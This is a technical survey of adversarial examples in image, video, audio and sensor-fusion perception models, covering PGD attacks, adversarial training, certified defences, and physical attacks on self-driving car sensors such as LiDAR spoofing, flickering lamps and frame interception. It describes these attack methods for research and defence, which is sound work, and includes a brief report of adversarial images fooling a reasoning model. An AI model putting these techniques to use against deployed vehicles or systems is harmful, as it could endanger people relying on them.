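# Adversarial robustness beyond images: video, audio and multi-sensor systems

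## Adversarial examples in image classifiers

An adversarial example is an input changed on purpose, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues reported that tiny, carefully chosen changes to an image could make a neural network misclassify it. Most research since then has concerned image classifiers, which take one picture and return one label. The same weakness exists in models that take video or speech, in detectors that use LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses), and in vehicles that combine several sensors. Researchers in those fields borrowed most of their attacks, defences and vocabulary from the work on images.

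The standard illustration of an adversarial example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, correctly classified a picture of a panda with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow and his colleagues then shifted each pixel value by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The picture looked the same to a person, but GoogLeNet now classified it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

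### What the attacker may change and know

Without a limit on the change, an attacker could succeed by replacing the panda with a photograph of a gibbon. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, usually a bound on a norm, which measures the size of the change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value in the image. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. The most common test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32-pixel photographs in ten classes, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. This allows each of the 3,072 colour values in a picture to change by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps, or about 3% of the range.

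Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, they know everything about the model, including its weights. In a black-box attack, they have no access to its internals, so they either send it queries and watch the outputs, or compute adversarial examples on a substitute model and hope that these transfer, meaning that they also fool the target model. How well examples transfer depends on the substitute. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) attacked a defended CIFAR-10 network that classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. White-box attacks cut its accuracy to 45.8%. Examples computed on a separately trained copy with the same defence cut it to 64.2%, and examples from an undefended copy only to 86.0%.

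A universal perturbation is one fixed change that fools a model on many inputs. The attacker can prepare it in advance, without seeing the image it will be added to, which makes it useful against live inputs.

Papers often report two scores. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the model classifies correctly under attack. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel et al., 2025) defines attack success rate as the share of initially correctly classified images that the model misclassifies under attack. A model with 90% clean accuracy and 60% robust accuracy therefore has an attack success rate of 33% (30/90), not 40%.

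### Why small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect with a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. If the attacker changes every input value by ε and matches the sign of each change to the sign of its weight, every change raises the score. With n weights of average magnitude m, the score rises by εmn.

If a linear model has 1,000 weights of size 0.01, and each input changes by 0.03 in the direction of its weight's sign, the score shifts by 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.3. If the signs of the changes are random, most contributions cancel and the typical shift is only √1,000 × 0.01 × 0.03, or about 0.01. Both changes have the same ℓ∞ norm, but the first moves the score about thirty times as far. For n inputs, this ratio is √n. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values, so its ratio is close to 390.

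This is why a classifier can withstand ordinary sensor noise but fail against noise of the same strength chosen to fool it, and why training on random noise hardly helps. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with random noise added, it misclassified 86.2% of adversarial examples, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

Deep networks are only roughly linear, so the linear explanation of adversarial examples weakens as the perturbation budget grows. Mądry and colleagues found successful perturbations that pointed partly against the direction expected under linearity. A single linear step is a poor test of a defended network, even though it is enough to break an undefended one.

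### Projected gradient descent

The attacker's task is a constrained maximisation. Write x for the image, y for its correct label, θ for the model's weights and L for the loss, a number that is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The attacker wants the change δ that solves

max L(θ, x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which uses a linear approximation of the loss to find a perturbation in one step. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every input value, then moves each value by ε, the maximum change allowed, in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each one.

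1. Start from a random point within the budget around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each input value at the current point.
3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Project: pull any value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the limit.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds, and if the attack fails, perhaps try again from another random start.

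The update is xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))), where Π is the projection. The method raises the loss, but it is called "descent" because it descends on the negative loss. An attacker who wants one particular wrong label lowers the loss for that label instead.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst change within the budget, because a neural network's loss surface has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by running PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The runs ended at different points but with very similar losses. Based on this result, the team conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients would do much better, and that a network that resists PGD would therefore resist all such attacks.

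### Adversarial training and certified robustness

That conjecture is the basis of adversarial training, still the main defence. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the loss small after the attacker has done their worst:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The trainer runs PGD against the current network for every batch of images, then updates the weights on the attacked images with their correct labels. The gradient at the inner maximum is a valid direction for reducing the outer quantity, by Danskin's theorem. Neural networks don't strictly meet the theorem's conditions, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in Mądry and colleagues' experiments.

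The inner attack has to be strong. A CIFAR-10 network they trained on one-step FGSM examples scored 95.1% against FGSM but 0.0% against PGD. The same architecture trained on PGD examples reached the 45.8% mentioned above. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% with ordinary training.

Such figures are only upper bounds on robustness, because a better attack may exist. Certified robustness replaces the test with a proof that no change within a stated budget can alter the output. The main route for large networks is randomized smoothing, which Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, a review of robustness testing, traces to Cohen and colleagues. The defender adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the image many times over, classifies every noisy copy, and returns the most frequent label. Suppose that this label comes up with probability at least p₁ and any other with probability at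 most p₂. Then no change with an ℓ2 norm below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can alter the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The reason is that a small shift of the image only slightly shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and two clouds that overlap heavily must produce similar proportions of labels.

With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, R is about 0.64. The argument doesn't depend on the network's internals, so it works for any architecture. However, the defender must run the network many times per image to estimate p₁, the guarantee holds only with a chosen statistical confidence, and heavy noise lowers accuracy. The radius is also fairly small. Shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 produces a change with an ℓ2 norm of 1.74, far outside that radius.

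### Why a defence must face an adaptive attack

Many defences without a proof of robustness have turned out to hide the gradient rather than remove the adversarial examples. For example, if a defence rounds the pixel values, the gradient through the rounding step is zero almost everywhere, so PGD cannot use it to find adversarial examples. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, still finds them. It can replace the rounding with a smooth function when computing gradients, average gradients over many draws if the defence is random, or use no gradients at all.

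Even Mądry and colleagues ran into this problem. Their digit classifier seemed to resist ℓ2 changes large enough to alter the digit itself, but an attack that didn't use gradients showed that it was much more fragile. The network's first layer had learned to threshold the pixels, which probably masked the gradient.

Talluri describes how often published defences proved weaker than first reported. Athalye and colleagues broke seven defences from a single 2018 conference by working around obscured gradients. Croce and Hein then built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning, and ran it on more than 50 defended models in 2020. In all but one case, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, often by more than ten percentage points.

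Defended image classifiers are now usually tested with AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that is not tailored to each defence. *RobustBench*, a public ranking of these classifiers by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, therefore also records the lowest accuracy that anyone has obtained with other attacks. One entry, a network with an added stabilising block, fell from 71.28% accuracy under AutoAttack to 64.20% once the attack included examples transferred from the network it was built on. Another, MeanSparse, fell from 75.28% to 73.10% under an adaptive attack and lost first place.

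Croce and colleagues exclude from their ranking defences that have zero gradients, use randomness or run an optimisation loop for each input, except those with provable guarantees. These features often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports that a randomised defence, the kind this rule covers, scores 76.63% on CIFAR-10 under a version of AutoAttack that averages gradients over 20 random draws. That is higher than any figure in the ranking. The result may hold up, but randomised defences have a poor record. For example, diffusion purification, which uses a generative model to clean the image before classification, looked strong until Kassis and colleagues, in work that Talluri summarises, computed its gradients correctly and sampled its randomness properly.

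### Where image robustness stands in 2026

Undefended classifiers have almost no robustness. The reference model on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list drops from 94.78% accuracy to 0.0% under attack. The best defended models are far more robust but less accurate on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this loss of accuracy in July 2026 for 186 defended models by comparing each with ordinary classifiers. The last column below averages the comparison over the 90 models for which Bunzel had the clean accuracy of an ordinary classifier with exactly the same architecture. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

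| Test set and budget | Best robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of that model | Average clean-accuracy loss, same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 84.97% | 95.54% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 59.68% | 78.62% | 8.5 points |

Mądry and colleagues' method scores 44.04% on the first of these tests, close to their own measurement, so the gain since 2017 is nearly 30 points. Much of that gain came from larger networks and synthetic training images, of which the current leader used 300 million. Progress at the top has slowed, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed that leader, which dates from 2024, first in June 2026. Provable accuracy is much lower. A verifiably robust network on the same list reaches 32.24% and classifies only 44.73%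 of clean images correctly.

Bunzel's averages include many old models and overstate how much clean accuracy the current CIFAR-10 leader loses. The leader's clean accuracy is about one point below that of RobustBench's undefended reference, but the reference is a smaller network trained without the synthetic images used for the leader, and the best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5%. The loss is clearer on CIFAR-100, where the ten most robust models average 74.87% on clean images and the median ordinary classifier trained without extra data gets 90%.

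General-purpose models that accept images remain vulnerable to adversarial examples even when they reason at length. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) cites a test of o1-v, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, on images that attackers had optimised against Google's Bard. The attacks transferred 46% of the time, and still 39% at the highest reasoning effort tested. In the paper's own experiments, extra reasoning mainly helped models already trained on adversarial images.

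### What the image setting assumes

All these figures assume a simple attack. The attacker has one input in digital form and can alter every part of it, whereas a system with several inputs needs a perturbation budget for each. The model also makes only one decision, returning a label that is either right or wrong, and nothing later in the system can correct an error or make it worse.

The norm is a poor proxy, in both directions, for what people notice. Zimmerli and colleagues laid coloured geometric masks over photographs, changing them far more than any usual budget allows. Six volunteers still named the objects more than 93% of the time, while the accuracy of most of the classifiers tested often fell sharply. Robustness within the norm also does not reliably extend to other changes. Croce and colleagues showed that under heavy artificial fog, an undefended CIFAR-10 model scored 74.4%,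 while three adversarially trained models scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. However, adversarial training does help on average across the full range of such corruptions.

PGD and adversarial training both need a differentiable path from the model's output back to its input, because they use the gradient to choose how to change each input value. In an image classifier, that path reaches the pixels. A physical attacker has to change the scene or the signal that reaches the sensor, and the steps between that change and the model's input may have no useful gradient.

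## Describing an attacker who can reach several inputs

A self-driving car may carry a camera, a LiDAR and a radar, and an attacker may be able to alter one of these inputs, two of them, or all three. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, extended the attack problem for images to cover every such case. Their attacker looks for the changes δ₁, …, δₙ that solve

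max L(f(x₁ + m₁ · δ₁, …, xₙ + mₙ · δₙ; θ), y),

subject to ‖δᵢ‖ₚ ≤ εᵢ for every i in A, and δᵢ = 0 for every i outside A.

- f is the model, θ its weights, and x₁, …, xₙ its n inputs. In the car, x₁ could be the image, x₂ the point cloud and x₃ the radar return.
- y is the correct output and L the loss, as in the image problem.
- A is the set of inputs that the attacker can reach. If that is only the camera, A = {1}.
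- δᵢ is the change to input i, and εᵢ is the perturbation budget for that input. The norm p is usually ∞ or 2.
- mᵢ is a mask, equal to 1 where the attacker may alter input i and 0 everywhere else.

With one input and a mask of ones, the formula reduces to that problem. PGD still works in the general case. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every input in A, moves each input by its own step size, and projects it back to its own budget. When A has one member, this is a single-source attack, as *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2022) defines it.

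Wang, Wu and colleagues used the masks to separate two kinds of attacker. A digital attacker may change every pixel or point. They roughly approximated a physical attacker by allowing changes only inside the boxes around cars.

The formula describes some attackers poorly. It lets the attacker choose each δᵢ independently, but someone who reshapes an object on the road changes the image and the point cloud together. Many of the pairs of changes it allows could not come from any possible object, so its worst case is too pessimistic for this attacker. The formula also requires an attacked input to have as many elements as the original, whereas a LiDAR attacker may add points and an audio attacker may cut or insert sound. *MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024), a certified defence for multimodal models, instead lets the attacker modify, add or delete at most rᵢ elements of input i, such as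 pixels, 3D points or audio frames.

### Budgets with no common scale

In their experiments, Wang, Wu and colleagues measure the image budget in units of colour intensity and the LiDAR budget in metres, and they note that the two are not directly comparable. Sound adds a third unit and injected LiDAR points a fourth. Each unit relates differently to what people notice and to the attacker's physical effort.

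| Unit of the budget | What people notice | Physical effort |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness steps per pixel | A few steps are hard to see, especially on a textured surface | None in a file; on a real object, the colours must survive printing, daylight and the camera |
| Decibels relative to the speech | Depends on pitch and timing as well as level | Grows with distance: in open air, sound loses about 6 dB each time the distance doubles |
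| Metres of displacement per LiDAR point | Nothing, unless a real object has changed shape | The attacker must reshape an object or alter the timing of laser returns |
| Number of injected points | Nothing, since the laser light is infrared | Depends on how many false returns the equipment can place in one scan |

A perturbation of the same relative size can be easier to notice in speech than in an image. The usual image budget of 8/255 is about 3% of the brightness range, and few viewers notice the change. A noise at 3% of the speech's amplitude is about 30 dB below the speech (20 · log₁₀ of the amplitude ratio), and listeners can often hear it in the pauses between words. An attacker can hide it better by exploiting masking, the ear's failure to pick out a quiet sound close to a louder one. Kapoor, Pradhan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems*, credit Qin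 and colleagues with using masking to make adversarial speech imperceptible.

LiDAR budgets mostly reflect what an attacker can do. Shifting a point by 0.3 m, a budget that Wang, Wu and colleagues used in adversarial training, means shifting the timing of a laser return by two nanoseconds. A bystander would not see injected points, whether there were 20 or 200. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) sets the limit at 200 because earlier spoofing experiments had achieved that number.

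A claim that a model's camera input is more fragile than its LiDAR input depends on the budget the experimenter chose for each. Dividing each change by its own budget makes the numbers look comparable, but they are comparable only if using up one budget is as hard, or as noticeable, as using up the other. Reporting the model's accuracy for many combinations of budgets is more informative.

Wang, Fu and colleagues point out that merging the inputs' separate limits into one also changes which attacks are allowed. Suppose that two inputs each have an ℓ2 limit of 1. An attacker who uses both limits in full makes a joint change of length √2, so a proof that covers joint changes only up to length 1 misses this attack. A proof up to length √2 would cover it, but would also have to cover a change of length √2 to one input alone, which the original limits forbid. A defender who needs a proof does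 better to keep the limits separate.

### The same budget on a larger input

Comparisons can also mislead even when the unit stays the same. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values, and a clip of 32 such frames has about 4.8 million. If every value may change by up to 8/255, the largest possible ℓ2 change is 8/255 times the square root of the number of values, which is 12.2 for the image and 68.9 for the clip.

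Conversely, an ℓ2 budget of 12.2 allows a uniform change of 8 brightness steps in the image but only 1.4 in the clip. Spread evenly, the certified radius of 0.64 worked out earlier covers 0.4 of a brightness step per value in the image and 0.07 in the clip.

In Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model, the attacker's advantage over random noise rises from 388 for the image to almost 2,200 for the clip. A model that averages over frames gives each value less weight, so video models are not necessarily 5.7 times as fragile. Five seconds of sound at 16,000 samples per second has 80,000 values, about half as many as the single image. A LiDAR scan has no fixed size because the number of points depends on how many pulses come back.

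### Four points of access

An attacker can alter a stored file, the scene, the signal on its way to the sensor, or the data link between the sensor and the model. In *SoK*, a review of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) found that what the attacker can alter tends to go with how much the attacker is assumed to know about the model. Camera attacks mostly change the physical scene, and some work without knowledge of the model. LiDAR and radar attacks mostly interfere with the sensor, and studies of them usually assume a white-box attacker. A difference in success rates between camera and LiDAR attacks may therefore partly reflect how much the researchers assumed the attacker knew.

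An attacker who can edit a stored file has the easiest task. They can see the whole input, change any part of it, and take as long as they like. Having enough time matters because attacks can be slow to compute. *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2019) mentions a method that needs about an hour for one speech recording. The attacker can use any of the white-box or black-box methods described earlier.

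An attacker who changes the scene, for instance with a sticker or a reshaped object, must finish the work before the vehicle approaches. The object has to fool the model from every distance and angle at which the vehicle will see it. Optimising the object takes thousands of steps, too many to record each version on a road, so the attacker needs a simulation of the sensors that also supplies gradients. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) assumes an attacker who buys or rents the same type of vehicle as the target, reverse-engineers its perception software, and records images and LiDAR scans of the chosen road.

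An attacker who uses laser light, sound or radio waves to interfere with a sensor's signal often has to match the sensor's timing. According to *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (2024), synchronised LiDAR attacks require precise advance knowledge of the scanning pattern, while asynchronous ones do not and so are easier to deploy. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reviewed physical signal attacks on sensors in *SoK* and found that most studies assume the attacker can examine an identical device in advance but cannot touch the victim's. The attacker then has to judge success from outside, for example by watching how the system behaves.

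Live speech is harder to attack because the attacker cannot hear the rest of the sentence in advance. If it takes d samples to compute and play a sound, Gong and colleagues let the change at time t depend only on speech up to time t − d − 1. At 16,000 samples per second, a delay of a tenth of a second is 1,600 samples. Waiting to hear more of the utterance gives the attacker more information but leaves less speech to alter. *Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage* (2021) addresses the delay by predicting which disturbance will work on the words to come. A universal perturbation avoids the problem but cannot adapt to what the speaker says.

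An attacker usually has to break into the system to reach the data link. The intruder can then replay an old LiDAR scan or intercept camera frames before the operating system processes them. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) includes frame interception in its survey of attacks. The intruder can set the data values exactly but has to supply them as fast as the sensor does.

Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, measured how hard it is to attack a camera feed in real time. They used a small robot car whose camera delivered 30 frames per second, which left 33 milliseconds for each frame. They ran ten steps of PGD on every third frame, using the car's own computer. Processing time rose by 3,360% and the frame rate fell by 68.5%, so the attack also worked as a denial of service.

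The mean steering deviation under PGD was 0.42 in the controller's units. This is a poor measure of PGD at full strength because, with the settings used, the gradient steps could move each value only a tenth of the perturbation budget from its random starting point. An attacker who can overwrite the model's output has little need for an adversarial example. When Nguyen and colleagues did this, the deviation was 0.72 and processing time rose by 2.1%.

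### Can the attacker deceive every sensor at once?

Engineers often treat sensor fusion as a defence, on the assumption that an attacker cannot deceive all the sensors at once. As Cao and colleagues put the argument, if at least one sensor is free of attack, some fusion algorithm could always rely on it. But a given vehicle may not use such an algorithm, which would also have to work out which sensor to trust.

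*A Secure Sensor Fusion Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2021) makes a stricter assumption for sensors that all measure the same distance. Attackers can switch between sensors over time but cannot control more than half of them at once. Outvoting one false reading takes at least three sensors, because two that disagree are tied. The assumption also does not cover a camera and a LiDAR, which measure different quantities.

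People often argue for fusion by multiplying failure probabilities. In the Intel paper *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, Weast (2020) considers two sensing subsystems that each fail dangerously once in 10⁴ hours. If they are independent, they fail together only once in 10⁸ hours. Weast stresses that redundancy alone does not provide independence, because a system that merges all its sensors into one channel may still depend on every one of them.

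If three independent deceptions each succeed with probability 0.1, all three succeed with probability 0.001. If they share a single cause, such as one object that fools every sensor, the joint probability is 0.1. Even a rare common cause can account for most of the joint probability. If a common cause deceives all three sensors with probability 0.01, and separate, independent causes bring each sensor's total probability of being deceived to 0.1, the joint probability is about 0.011, eleven times the figure for independent deceptions.

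*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) analyses three subsystems that vote on whether a situation is dangerous, and allows for some dependence between their errors. Each subsystem misses a danger with probability at most p and raises a false alarm with probability at most p. For any two of them, the probability that both make the same kind of error is at most c · p², where c = 1 if their errors are independent. The probability that the majority makes either kind of error is then at most 6cp². With p = 10⁻⁵ per hour and c = 1, the bound is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which meets the paper's target of one such error in a billion hours.

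The paper's argument for a small c is that sensors have different natural weaknesses, since bad weather affects cameras while irrelevant metal objects confuse radar. But an attacker can look for a weakness the sensors share. If whatever deceives one subsystem always deceives another, both err with probability p, and c must be at least 1/p, or 100,000. The bound then rises to 6p, or 6 × 10⁻⁵, which removes the benefit of squaring p. Attackers can also repeat whatever works, or wait for darkness or fog to weaken one sensor. Failure rates from ordinary driving don't include the effects of these tactics.

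The assumption is most plausible for attacks on the signal. Cao and colleagues note that attacking the camera and the LiDAR by separate means adds cost and requires precise synchronisation. Even so, Xiao and colleagues conclude that sensor fusion cannot completely defend against such attacks. The assumption is weaker for changes to the scene. *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks* (2023) assumes that a spoofer can reach only one LiDAR, but accepts that one adversarial object may compromise several. An intruder on a data link shared by all the sensors may reach every input.

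Few researchers have tested the assumption directly. Of the 48 studies in Khan and colleagues' review, 41 attacked the raw input and only six attacked the fusion stage. Sixteen proposed a defence based on fusion, often without evidence that it would stop the attack in question.

### How many sets of inputs to test

A tester who does not know which inputs the attacker can reach has to consider every possible set A. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ − 1 sets, because each input is either attacked or clean and the case with no attack is left out. Three inputs give 7 sets (three single inputs, three pairs and all three together), and five inputs give 31. If the tester also tries four budget levels for each attacked input, the number of cases rises to 124 for three inputs and 3,124 for five.

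A proof of robustness against an attacker who can change both the camera and LiDAR inputs also covers attacks on either sensor alone, at the same budgets, because the attacker can leave the other sensor unchanged. Experiments need to test each case separately, because PGD can miss the worst change. A joint attack may fail in a test even though an attack on the camera alone would have succeeded.

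## Video classifiers: attacks and defences across frames

A video classifier takes a clip, typically 16 to 90 frames long, and returns a label for the action in it, such as "juggling balls". Most experiments use clips from UCF-101 (13,320 videos in 101 classes), HMDB-51 (about 7,000 in 51 classes) or Kinetics-400 (about 250,000 in 400 classes). A clip is a stack of images, so PGD and the usual perturbation budgets apply to it unchanged. But the model also combines the frames, and an attacker can exploit how it does so.

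### How models combine frames

The simplest way for a video classifier to combine frames is to compute features for each frame with an image network and classify their mean. If an attacker shifts one frame's features by d, the mean over T frames shifts by d/T, or d/40 in a 40-frame clip.

A recurrent network processes the frames in order and keeps a running state, hₜ = g(hₜ₋₁, φ(xₜ)), where φ(xₜ) is the features of frame t. A change to the first frame alters h₁ and, through it, every later state. Its effect on the last state depends on the product of the T − 1 derivatives ∂hₜ/∂hₜ₋₁, so it fades if these are small. The LSTM and the GRU, two widely used recurrent designs, have gates that let information, including the effect of an adversarial change, persist for many frames.

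A 3D convolutional network applies filters that span several frames and a small area of each. In C3D, an early example, each filter covers three frames and 3×3 positions, and stacked layers extend this coverage to the whole clip. I3D builds its filters by repeating those of a trained image network across time. Attention-based models compute how much weight each patch of the video should give to other patches, including those in other frames. An altered patch that receives a lot of weight can therefore affect the features of many frames.

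The attacker has to decide which frames to alter, how to divide the total allowed change among them, and whether it should vary over time.

### Altering only a few frames

Wei, Zhu and Su (2018), in *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos*, tested how few frames an attacker needs. They penalised the perturbation with the ℓ2,1 norm, which takes the ℓ2 norm of the change to each frame and adds up the results:

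‖E‖₂,₁ = ‖E₁‖₂ + ‖E₂‖₂ + … + ‖E_T‖₂.

The ℓ2,1 norm adds up the ℓ2 norms of the individual frames, so for a given overall ℓ2 norm it is smaller when the perturbation is concentrated in a few frames. For example, a perturbation with an overall ℓ2 norm of 10 has an ℓ2,1 norm of 10 if it all sits in one frame. If it is spread evenly over 40 frames, each frame's share has a norm of 10/√40, or 1.58, and the ℓ2,1 norm is 63.

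The attack looks for the perturbation E that minimises

λ‖M · E‖₂,₁ − ℓ(y, J(X + M · E)),

where X is the clip, y its correct label, J the model, ℓ the loss and λ the weight of the penalty. M is a temporal mask, which works like the mask described earlier but allows or blocks changes to whole frames.

Even without a mask, the perturbation shrank from frame to frame and almost vanished towards the end of the clip. The recurrent model still mislabelled the last frames because the change to its state carried over from earlier frames. Wei, Zhu and Su then used the mask to restrict the perturbation to the start of 40-frame clips from UCF-101.

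| Frames altered | Clips misclassified | Mean absolute change |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 0.07 |
| 8 | 100% | 0.61 |
| 4 | 91.8% | 1.05 |
| 1 | 59.7% | 1.93 |

The attack penalises large changes but does not cap them, so these success rates were not measured at a fixed budget. The mean change grew almost 28-fold as the number of attacked frames fell to one. The spread through the network is also limited, as in one example the last four frames regained their correct labels.

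Wei, Zhu and Su compared recurrent models with one that averages across frames to test the role of memory. Altering the first 20 frames, half of each clip, fooled the LSTM and the GRU on every clip, a simpler recurrent network on 95.2% and the averaging model on 87.3%. This order fits their explanation that longer memory helps the attacker. But the averaging model was not much safer, because altering half the frames also shifts the average a lot.

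Altering a single frame can also fool a video classifier that has no recurrent state. In *Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks with Spatial Transformations*, Mu, Soriano Marcolino and colleagues (2021) attacked one such model, I3D, by altering one frame out of 40. The earlier method, applied to the first frame, succeeded on 10.12% of UCF-101 clips. Shifting pixels slightly as well as adding noise raised the success rate to 47.57%, and also searching for the most influential frame raised it to 99.89%. On a recurrent model the search hardly helped (57.22%, against 56.22% on the first frame), probably because a change to an early frame already has the most later frames to affect.

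The I3D figure also depends on how much distortion the experimenter allows. Mu and colleagues measured distortion with SSIM, an index of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical images. When they raised the minimum SSIM from 0.96 to 0.98, the attack success rate fell from 96.20% to 35.44%. In *Just One Moment*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2020) attribute the weakness to the structure of action-recognition models, and also report universal perturbations that need only one frame.

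These experiments are now mostly of historical interest, because attention-based models have since overtaken the architectures they used and current benchmarks let the attacker alter every frame. Choosing frames still matters to a black-box attacker, who needs to limit the number of queries. Ramesh Babu, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Evaluation for Video Models with Reinforcement Learning*, trained one agent to choose frames and another to choose regions within them. Against TSM, a network that passes some features between neighbouring frames, their best variant succeeded on 94% of UCF-101 clips with an average of 306 queries. An older heuristic search succeeded on 40% and needed 10,657 queries.

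### Attacks on a live stream

A camera feed is continuous, so a classifier cuts it into overlapping windows. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2018) studies an attacker who can add a perturbation to the feed but cannot tell where each window begins. This matters because the best change to a frame depends on its position in the window. Li and colleagues computed one perturbation for a frame as the fifth in a 16-frame window and another for the same frame as the ninth, and the two had a correlation of only 0.39. If the window moves forward one frame at a time, every frame appears in 16 windows, at a different position in each.

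Li and colleagues' solution is a universal perturbation of 16 frames, p₁ to p₁₆, which the attacker repeats without a break. A window that starts three frames late receives p₄, …, p₁₆, p₁, p₂, p₃, so they trained the perturbation on all 16 cyclic shifts. They also wanted to hide one chosen action while leaving the others correctly labelled, since a sudden run of absurd labels would reveal the attack.

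On UCF-101, the attack targeted clips of people applying lipstick. A perturbation trained on every offset made C3D misclassify 84% of these clips on average across all offsets, compared with 68.26% for one trained on a single offset. C3D still labelled 87.52% of the other clips correctly. On Jester, a collection of hand gestures, training on every offset raised the average success rate for the gesture "sliding hand right" from 52.42% to 85.14%.

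On UCF-101, repeating a single pattern on every frame worked about as well as changing the pattern between frames. Many of the dataset's actions are recognisable from a still picture, so C3D may have needed little motion information to classify them. For the gesture "shaking hands", where motion matters more, the repeated pattern succeeded 70.92% of the time and the changing pattern 79.03%. An attack's success rate on UCF-101 may therefore show little about how a model handles changes over time.

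Pony, Naeh and Mannor (2020), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks*, made videos flicker by shifting the colour of every pixel in a frame by the same amount, with a separate shift for each frame. For a 90-frame clip, the attacker chooses only 270 of these numbers, three per frame, compared with the 13.5 million values in the clip. A flicker tailored to a single video fooled the I3D classifier every time, with a mean change of 1% of the brightness range. A universal flicker, which is the same for every video, fooled it on 93.0% of Kinetics-400 clips. A version trained to work at any time offset from the start of the clip fooled it on 83.1%.

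The universal flicker is far from subtle. It could change brightness by up to 20% of the full range, compared with about 3% under the usual budget of 8/255, and when limited to 5% it fooled only 26.2% of clips. Random flicker with the same 20% limit fooled I3D on 32% to 48% of clips, depending on how Pony and colleagues sampled it. The optimised flicker fooled it on 93.0%, so optimisation added 45 points to the strongest random result, slightly less than half of the total.

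An attacker can produce this perturbation by changing the light in a room. In a demonstration with a colour-changing lamp, I3D labelled a person ironing as "drawing". The label changed only after a delay, because the model's 90-frame buffer first had to fill with altered frames. Pony and colleagues demonstrated the universal attack with the lamp too, but people in the room could see the flicker. They found that the visibility of a variation depends on its speed as well as its size. In one comparison, a slow variation averaging 7.45% of the range was less noticeable than a fast one averaging 2.97%, although the slow one is larger under any norm that ignores time.

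### Attacks computed on other models

An attacker can also fool a video model without access to any video model. In *Cross-Modal Transferable Adversarial Attacks from Images to Videos*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021) altered each frame separately until its intermediate features in an image network pointed in a very different direction from those of the original frame, as measured by cosine similarity. They then reassembled the frames and tested the clip on video models they had not used to create it.

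An attack that used four image networks together fooled six video models on an average of 77.88% of Kinetics-400 clips and 65.68% of UCF-101 clips. The perturbation budget was 16/255, twice the usual one, and the test included only clips that all six models had classified correctly.

The attack transfers because the early layers of image and video networks respond to similar patterns. All six targets used 3D versions of the image architecture ResNet, and the ordinary ResNet was the best single substitute, with an average success rate of 75% on Kinetics-400. Wei, Chen and colleagues may have overstated how well the method transfers in general, since they tested no target with a very different architecture. They also found that image networks were worse substitutes than one video model that captures motion well.

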